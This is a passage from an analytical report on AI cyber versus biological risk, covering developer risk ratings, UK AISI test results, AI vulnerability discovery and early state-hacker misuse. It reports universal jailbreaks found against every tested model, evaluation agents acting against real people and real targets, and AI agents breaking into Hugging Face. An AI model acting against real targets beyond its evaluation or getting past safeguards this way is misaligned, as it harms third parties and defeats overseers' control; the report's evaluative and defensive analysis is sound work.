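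A High rating mainly restricts release, but a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests.

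The interruption was therefore short. OpenAI's 2025 framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had left to define later. OpenAI decided both whether the model was dangerous enough to stop work and which safeguards would be enough to resume it. Even so, it delayed a flagship model and withheld some of the model's abilities because of cyber risk, which is strong evidence that it gave that risk weight. OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so a later Critical rating may not mean exactly what it did in September.

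The Frontier Model Forum is a joint body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told a committee of the US Congress on 4 June that the newest models' cyber capabilities posed "credible risks" to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He was especially concerned about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which had weak defences but had not always been worth a skilled attacker's time.

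But Meserole argued that progress had not jumped suddenly. Early in 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview. These scores are evidence about programming in general, and Meserole testified three months before Astra's rating. Because the hearing was about cybersecurity, his focus on it does not suggest that the Forum had become less worried about biology.

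### Has cyber overtaken biology?

OpenAI's formal ratings are now higher for cyber than for biology. Biology had the higher rating for o1 in 2024 and for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated High for biology in July 2025. Cyber also reached High in February 2026, and in September 2026 it rose above High, which is still the highest biological rating in the table.

Anthropic's thresholds show the opposite pattern, with two for biology and none for cyber. Yet the company's most visible restrictive action of 2026 was over cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a "striking leap" in scores on many tests. The model was also very good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic limited its release to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which lets them find and repair flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) noted that this decision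 gave one company unusual power.

Anthropic had responded less restrictively to biological risks. It released Claude Opus 4 to the public with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that blocked dangerous biological requests. The difference may reflect how much a delay helps, rather than a judgment that cyberattacks are now the worse danger. Delaying a model with strong cyber abilities gives software makers time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. A few months' delay would do much less against a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than most software repairs.

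The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, shows the same mismatch between tracking and action. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, calls cyber the biggest driver of change in the 186-page document, although cyber has no chapter or rating of its own there. Cyber affected two of Anthropic's judgements in ways that the list of thresholds does not show. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", mainly because models had acted against real targets during a British government evaluation of their cyber abilities. Its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 confirmed that the higher rating reflected incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also counted cyber-offence alongside coding and biology when it judged how much a rival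 could gain by training a model on Claude's outputs.

Google DeepMind's record is weaker evidence for either side. Its models triggered an alert for cyberattacks a few months before they triggered one for biology, but neither alert meant that a model had reached a critical level. Google responded to the biological alert by adding safeguards to the model, while its first response to the cyber alert was more testing.

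The levels of different companies also can't be compared directly. OpenAI's High in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with a basic technical background, but CB-1 requires that they be able to use the weapon as well as make it, and that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, not a degree of danger, and an alert at Google DeepMind means that a threshold may be close. Even within OpenAI's framework, Critical in cyber and Critical in biology are not equally bad outcomes, because OpenAI defined each by an ability rather than by a common number of expected deaths. Astra's higher rating in cyber means that it passed a demanding cyber threshold, not that OpenAI expects more harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

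Concern about biological weapons also rose in 2026. In February, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to produce new chemical or biological weapons. By 9 June, the company had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This concern differs from the one behind the ASL-3 decision, which was about novices rather than groups that already have money and trained staff.

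Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Two weeks earlier, it had revised that threshold to match more closely the danger it had in mind. To cross it, a model must now be able to stand in, from design to release, for one of a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Under the 2025 wording of CBRN-4, which required only substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme, Anthropic might have found it harder to place Mythos 5 below the threshold. The unchanged classification therefore does not reflect a considerable change in what the company believed its models could do.

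The overall biological ratings changed less. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "low", the highest of its four ratings, with substantial uncertainty. In August it kept that rating but raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of weapon because of a failure in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block dangerous biological requests were off for all traffic from the contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access during this period, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The same fault stopped the system from recording which requests it would have flagged.

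The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presented this failure as the most serious matter in the August report, although most press coverage led with misalignment. Anthropic later checked the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The failure began in the month the company announced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 safeguards were one of the clearest examples of a company acting on biological risk, but for nearly a year they were less complete than Anthropic's published description suggested.

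## Tests and trend reports of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests many developers' models for dangerous abilities, including in cyberattacks and biology, sometimes before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rate their own models, and a high rating can delay a product, but AISI doesn't sell models. It publishes test results rather than risk ratings, so readers have to judge how much weight it gives each risk mainly from the order, length and wording of its publications.

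### From the first results to the Trends Report

The British government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024. In May 2024, AISI published its first results, on five unnamed, publicly available models. Several of them answered more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. The best models solved over half of 83 capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises for high-school students but made little progress on 12 for university students.

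That post covered cyber first, but it gave somewhat more space to chemistry and biology and listed them first in its plans for further testing. Six months later, AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* gave cyberattacks, resistance to human control and mass manipulation as examples of risks to measure, and didn't mention biology in that passage. A few examples in a blog post are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the institute began with biology and later turned to cyber.

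On 14 February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The new name fits biological weapons and cyberattacks equally well, since both threaten national security. The institute's first trend report, published that December, gave more space to biology than to cyberattacks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Its chapter on dangerous abilities starts with chemistry and biology, which take up seven pages with five charts. Cyber follows with three pages and three charts, plus another chart in an earlier chapter. The executive summary and the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cover cyber before chemistry and biology.

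AISI used stronger wording for biology than for cyber. It wrote that models had "far surpassed" PhD-level experts in some areas, and that some barriers restricting risky research to trained specialists were eroding. In cyber, it described models as "just beginning" to complete expert-level tasks.

### The December 2025 results side by side

| Test | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
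| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | The best models succeed 50% of the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023 | Linking many steps into one attack |
| Cyber tasks at expert level | In 2025, a model completed one for the first time | The same |
| Cyber range with nine stages | Models increasingly pass the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two | Success across a whole attack, since AISI scored each stage separately |
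| Biology questions | Up to 60% above experts, who scored 38% | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
| Advice on failed experiments | Almost 90% above experts, who scored 44% in biology | Whether a novice could carry out the advice |
| Written laboratory instructions | Feasible for some experiments since late 2024 | Whether a novice could follow them |
| Design of plasmids, circular pieces of DNA | Models find the right sequences but struggle to put a whole design together | Work in a laboratory |

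The cyber and biology results use different scales. AISI sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. AISI defines the lower levels less clearly. Its summary of milestones puts apprentice level at less than a year of experience, while the glossary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at one to three years.

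In biology, people with PhDs or equivalent experience answered the same difficult questions as the models. The experts scored only 38%, so the best model's score, 60% above theirs, was about 61%. The results show that a model can give better written answers than many specialists, but not that biological weapons are closer than serious cyberattacks, even though models passed the experts in biology first.

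Some of the biology tests came closer to practical work. AISI scored written instructions out of ten for feasibility, then tried a selection in a laboratory. It also found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus than those with only the internet. In another test, AISI showed models photographs of problems a novice might encounter, such as a contaminated dish. In mid-2025, a model gave better advice than the experts it was compared with for the first time.

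AISI also tested developers' safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. For biological requests, finding one took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other subjects. This suggests that companies put more effort into preventing biological misuse, but AISI noted that a subject with few harmless uses may also be easier to block.

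### How fast cyber ability is growing

The Trends Report also tracked the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. It puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in the test. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

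In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. A horizon of 16 minutes would reach about 45 or 94 minutes after one year, and about 2 or 9 hours after two.

AISI treats the revision as a sign that progress has sped up, though the choice of starting date may explain part of the change. The 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, first appeared. The Trends Report chart with the 8-month doubling time goes back to 2022. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

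Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks were now too short. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what these models could do for an attacker willing to pay for more computing.

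The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers an AISI comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Across its tests, AISI put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A developer that restricts a model because of its cyber abilities may therefore gain only a few months before a model without those restrictions catches up.

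### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology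 that controls industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a defended network. The model starts with access to the network, which has vulnerabilities for it to exploit. The network has no defensive tools or security staff to respond, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

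*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes another reason for doubt. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage, but it does not show that either model is incapable of causing it.

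Testing these abilities is also risky. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

On 1 December, AISI announced results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range has stronger protections, including software that guards individual machines, and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours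 and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for the same model, which may refer to its fastest run.

Zero Energy addresses the objection that earlier ranges were poorly protected, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' security features. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines outside them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

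Official statements about AI's cyber capabilities became much stronger within a year. In December 2025, AISI wrote that models "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage attacks. After Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post, AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

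### Why biology has no comparable public series

AISI has updated its public cyber results several times since the Trends Report, but it has no comparable series for biology. It planned to publish the Trends Report regularly, which would cover both fields. A second edition does not seem to have appeared by October 2026, when AISI's website still linked to the first.

A computer can score most cyber tests exactly. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model either finds the hidden text or does not. Biology answers need judgement, and in 2024 AISI used another AI model to grade them. The grader rarely accepted an answer that human experts considered wrong, but it disagreed with them more often about which answers were partly right. Agreement between the grader and the experts was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the experts themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AISI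 has since improved the grader, but checking laboratory instructions still sometimes takes a real experiment, whereas testers can easily rerun a simulated network.

Cyber results are also easier to present as a trend. A time horizon in minutes or hours can keep growing as long as AISI can devise longer tasks. A biology exam has a maximum score, and once models outscore experts, it is harder to tell how further gains would affect what someone could do in a laboratory.

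AISI also withholds some of what it learns. It said it withheld the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and it removed the task names from its photograph test. The Trends Report mentions laboratory studies with novices but gives few of their results, although AISI hoped to release more. Publishing cyber results has a clearer benefit, because the NCSC can use them to tell organisations what to fix. Legal limits probably also restrict AISI's laboratory tests, but they matter much less for written questions.

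The lack of new biology figures therefore does not mean that AISI stopped testing for biological weapons risks or became less concerned about them. AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it was still assessing models for chemical and biological misuse and comparing them with developers' own thresholds. But the published cyber results are more recent. They include GPT-6.2 Astra, while the biology results in the Trends Report cover only models released by October 2025.

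## AI systems that find software vulnerabilities on their own

In autonomous vulnerability discovery, an AI system looks for zero-day vulnerabilities with little or no human direction. Most of AISI's cyber exercises, by contrast, have answers that the testers know in advance. AI systems had found only a few zero-day vulnerabilities this way by the end of 2024, but thousands by late 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview largely because of how well the model found such flaws and turned them into attacks.

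### How the search works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to find vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. If the program behaves properly, the model drops or revises its guess. If the program fails, the model writes a report with steps to reproduce the failure.

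To make the search efficient, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, and the researchers start with the highest-rated files. They give each copy of the model a different file so that the copies don't all find the same flaw. A final copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

Running the program made the method practical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to inspect risky code without running it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that those models raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Newer systems write and run their own tests, so they can discard suspected flaws they cannot reproduce.

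This confirmation step makes the evidence unusually hard to dispute. Anyone with the same version of the program can repeat the test and see the same failure, without trusting the model or the company that built it. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should leave alone, are the easiest to check because a standard tool detects them automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real. Memorized answers are a common worry when models take biology exams, but a model cannot have remembered a previously unknown flaw from its training data.

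The test confirms only that the program misbehaves, not that an attacker could gain anything from the failure. No automatic check exists for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because the computer is doing exactly what the code tells it. Someone has to judge what the programmer intended. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so the best-supported evidence covers only some of the flaws that attackers use.

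### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

In the autumn of 2024, Google's Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, the agent's first discovery in real software. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's security research team, reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro and that such models are well suited to finding variants of already reported flaws. That is easier than starting from nothing. However, Google's researchers could not find the same flaw by fuzzing, the traditional method of feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

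In August 2024, a competitor's AI system found a real bug in SQLite during the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, before Big Sleep had found one (DARPA, 2024). In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, this time in versions already in use, before anyone could exploit it (reported in The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, 2025). Nobody can tell from a few announced successes how often a system misses a flaw, because the number of flaws in a real program is unknown.

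The AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting flaws in real programs, so the organisers knew how many there were to find. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems searched 54 million lines of C and Java code. The scoring favoured quick repairs and accurate reports, so a team could not win just by listing suspicious code.

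According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, one of which the program's maintainers had found and fixed in the meantime. CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 unplanned flaws in Java and none of the six in C. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

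DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides that announced the results, counts several kinds of success as a task, including proving that a flaw exists, repairing it and assessing a bug report. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of finding a new flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, although they spent some of that money finding flaws that other teams also found.

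The same slides are the source of a figure that the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses twice. They put the number of planted flaws at 70, of which the seven finalists' systems together found 54, or 77%. DARPA later found that only 63 flaws had been planted and corrected the share to 86%. Because this is a combined result, no single system can have found more than 86%. The International AI Safety Report, however, attributes the 77% to a single AI system. Its summary of the cyber chapter adds that this system placed in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The DARPA final had only seven teams, all using AI systems, so the summary seems to have merged the results of two competitions.

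The correction makes the joint result look better and any single system's result less certain, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the teams improved between the two rounds. They found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25% in the semifinal, then repaired 68% in the final a year later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another vulnerability had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty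 line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack.

When Anthropic made the announcement, software makers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws, so the company withheld the details and outsiders could check very little. Anthropic (2026) has since published a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, and from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list post that copied the count at the time.

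| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, almost all by outside firms | 1,752, all of which the model had rated high or critical | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Outsiders have therefore confirmed about 6,000 findings, only 16% of the candidates. The firms that checked them work for Anthropic. They also look at the apparently serious flaws first, so their 94% figure may not hold for the rest. The November totals include flaws that other Claude models found. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported straight to maintainers, without the independent check.

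A finding can be confirmed as a real flaw without being a vulnerability. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach them.

Curl is a file-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes the scan he received, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 pointed to real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, all minor, under a standard that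 the project had recently raised. The fix suggested in one report would have created the flaw it described.

The second curl result agrees quite well with Anthropic's own figures. In it, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, compared with the 94% that the outside firms found. But curl's maintainers regarded 11% of the reports as vulnerabilities. curl is an extreme case, because people have searched its code for decades and other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes within a year. A less carefully maintained program would probably yield more vulnerabilities.

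In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026, it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These figures are better evidence than Anthropic's totals because Mozilla's engineers examined and fixed each flaw. However, Mozilla had early access to the model and worked closely with Anthropic.

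Anthropic's severity ratings have held up less well than its claim that the flaws exist. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had confirmed that 62% of the flaws the model rated high or critical were both real and that serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for flaws that both had rated. The model rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

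Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, considers AI tools very useful for finding them. But he also found that Anthropic's public headline count gave 421 repaired flaws when its detailed public ledger showed 202. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. The thousands in Anthropic's announcements therefore show roughly how large the search was, but they are a poor measure of how many dangerous flaws exist.

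A separate dispute is whether Mythos Preview was much better than other models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that it finds flaws better than its rivals do. Stenberg also saw no sign of this in his report and called the excitement mostly marketing. But he wrote that all modern AI models are now good at this work and far better than traditional code analysers. If several developers' models can do the same thing, restricting one achieves less.

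### The terms of release

In its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

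The company wanted to release models this capable more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 6 October 2026 it replaced the original arrangement with three tiers of access, which also cover newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Security professionals can apply for these tiers. The company now restricts a set of abilities instead of one model, and qualified users can use those abilities with fewer blocks than the public.

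### From a flaw to an intrusion

To use a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of achieving something through the flaw, such as taking control of a computer. An intrusion also requires getting into a particular organisation, moving between its machines and avoiding notice. AI systems have made the most progress at finding flaws, but by late 2026 there was evidence that they could also develop exploits and carry out intrusions.

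Anthropic was more worried by the exploits than by the flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a main reason for its limited release. In one test, Anthropic gave its models flaws that Mozilla had already repaired in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in a FreeBSD server program and built an exploit that gave complete control of the machine from anywhere on the internet, with no human help after the first request. Exploits, like flaws, are easy to check, because a tester can see whether the exploit gives the attacker control.

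These searches yielded far more flaws than exploits. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview from about 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst failure it could cause on a five-level scale. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of a program ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's other defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. Its successful kernel exploits started from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

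According to Mozilla, one serious flaw is seldom enough to break into a computer. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, so an attacker who takes over that process must find another flaw to get out of it, and then get past the operating system's defences. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if it makes the program fail in a way that might be exploitable with enough effort, usually without building an exploit to check. Its 180 high-severity flaws should therefore not be counted as 180 ways to break into a computer. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried one route out of the restricted process and failed because an earlier change to the browser's design had closed it.

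Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit by the morning. If that is typical, the model gives beginners an ability that used to take years to acquire. Whether AI can do this for novices is also a question in biology. The evidence here is an anecdote from the company's own staff, with no comparison to engineers who lacked the model, and people who work at an AI company are not ordinary beginners.

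There is less evidence that AI systems can carry out complete intrusions. Models have taken over AISI's simulated networks, where no defenders responded, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither result shows how often a criminal with such a model would succeed against an organisation with an alert security team. Many intruders also get in without a newly found flaw, using stolen passwords or flaws that became public long ago.

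### Does the ability help attackers or defenders more?

Anthropic argues that defenders will gain more in the long run. When fuzzing tools appeared, people feared they would help attackers. To some extent they did, but the tools are now a routine part of securing software. Defenders can also search their own code before they release it. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who believes the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

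Curl gives some reason for caution about this. After the Mythos scan found a single vulnerability, a community effort led to fixes for 18 in one release, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Even a strong model's search of a very well-tested program had left many flaws to find. Programmers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Holley may be right about a project with Mozilla's staff and money, but much of the world's software has neither.

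Another objection is Bengio's point that an intruder usually can't read the target's source code. Big Sleep and the DARPA finalists had access to the source code they were searching, as did Mythos Preview in most of the published work with it. The objection is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read it too and companies everywhere build it into their products. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that they used this to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. In April, none of those flaws had been both fixed and made public, so outsiders had little to check.

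Developers also choose which results to announce. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had been fixed and the details were secret. Anthropic had partly anticipated this complaint by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match. This prevents Anthropic from changing a finding afterwards, but it does not cover searches that found nothing. The best protection against selective reporting has come from results that the developer did not control, such as the DARPA final, in which the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, and Stenberg's accounts of what curl received.

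The most serious problem for defenders is that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. By November 2026, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic thinks its count misses some repairs, and many of the reports were recent. But it also wrote in May that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few open-source projects could call on that many people.

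AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, which may narrow the gap. The DARPA systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, which they could change without anyone else's agreement. Stenberg found the repairs that came with the November reports less useful. Some were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

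A repair also protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an article on the DARPA final, said that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Mythos Preview shortens the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw. Given a list of 100 known Linux flaws, the model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and succeeded in exploiting more than half of those.

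Keeping a flaw secret while its maintainer repairs it helps only if nobody else finds it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers could too. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model at some point between August and November 2026, when maintainers had still not repaired most of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

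## Real intrusions in which AI took part

Attackers were using AI well before Mythos Preview existed. In 2023, state-linked hackers mostly asked chatbots for translations and help with simple code. By 2026, some attackers chose a target and left AI agents to do most of the break-in. Observed use like this is the grade of evidence closest to actual harm, but nearly all of the evidence comes from technology companies describing what they found on their own systems.

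### From chatbot questions to extortion

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how each group used the models. Forest Blizzard, of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar. North Korea's Emerald Sleet drafted text that was probably meant for phishing emails to experts on the region. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm sought help with evading detection on computers it had broken into. Two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, used models for research, translation and scripts. The model refused Salmon Typhoon's request for code that looked malicious.

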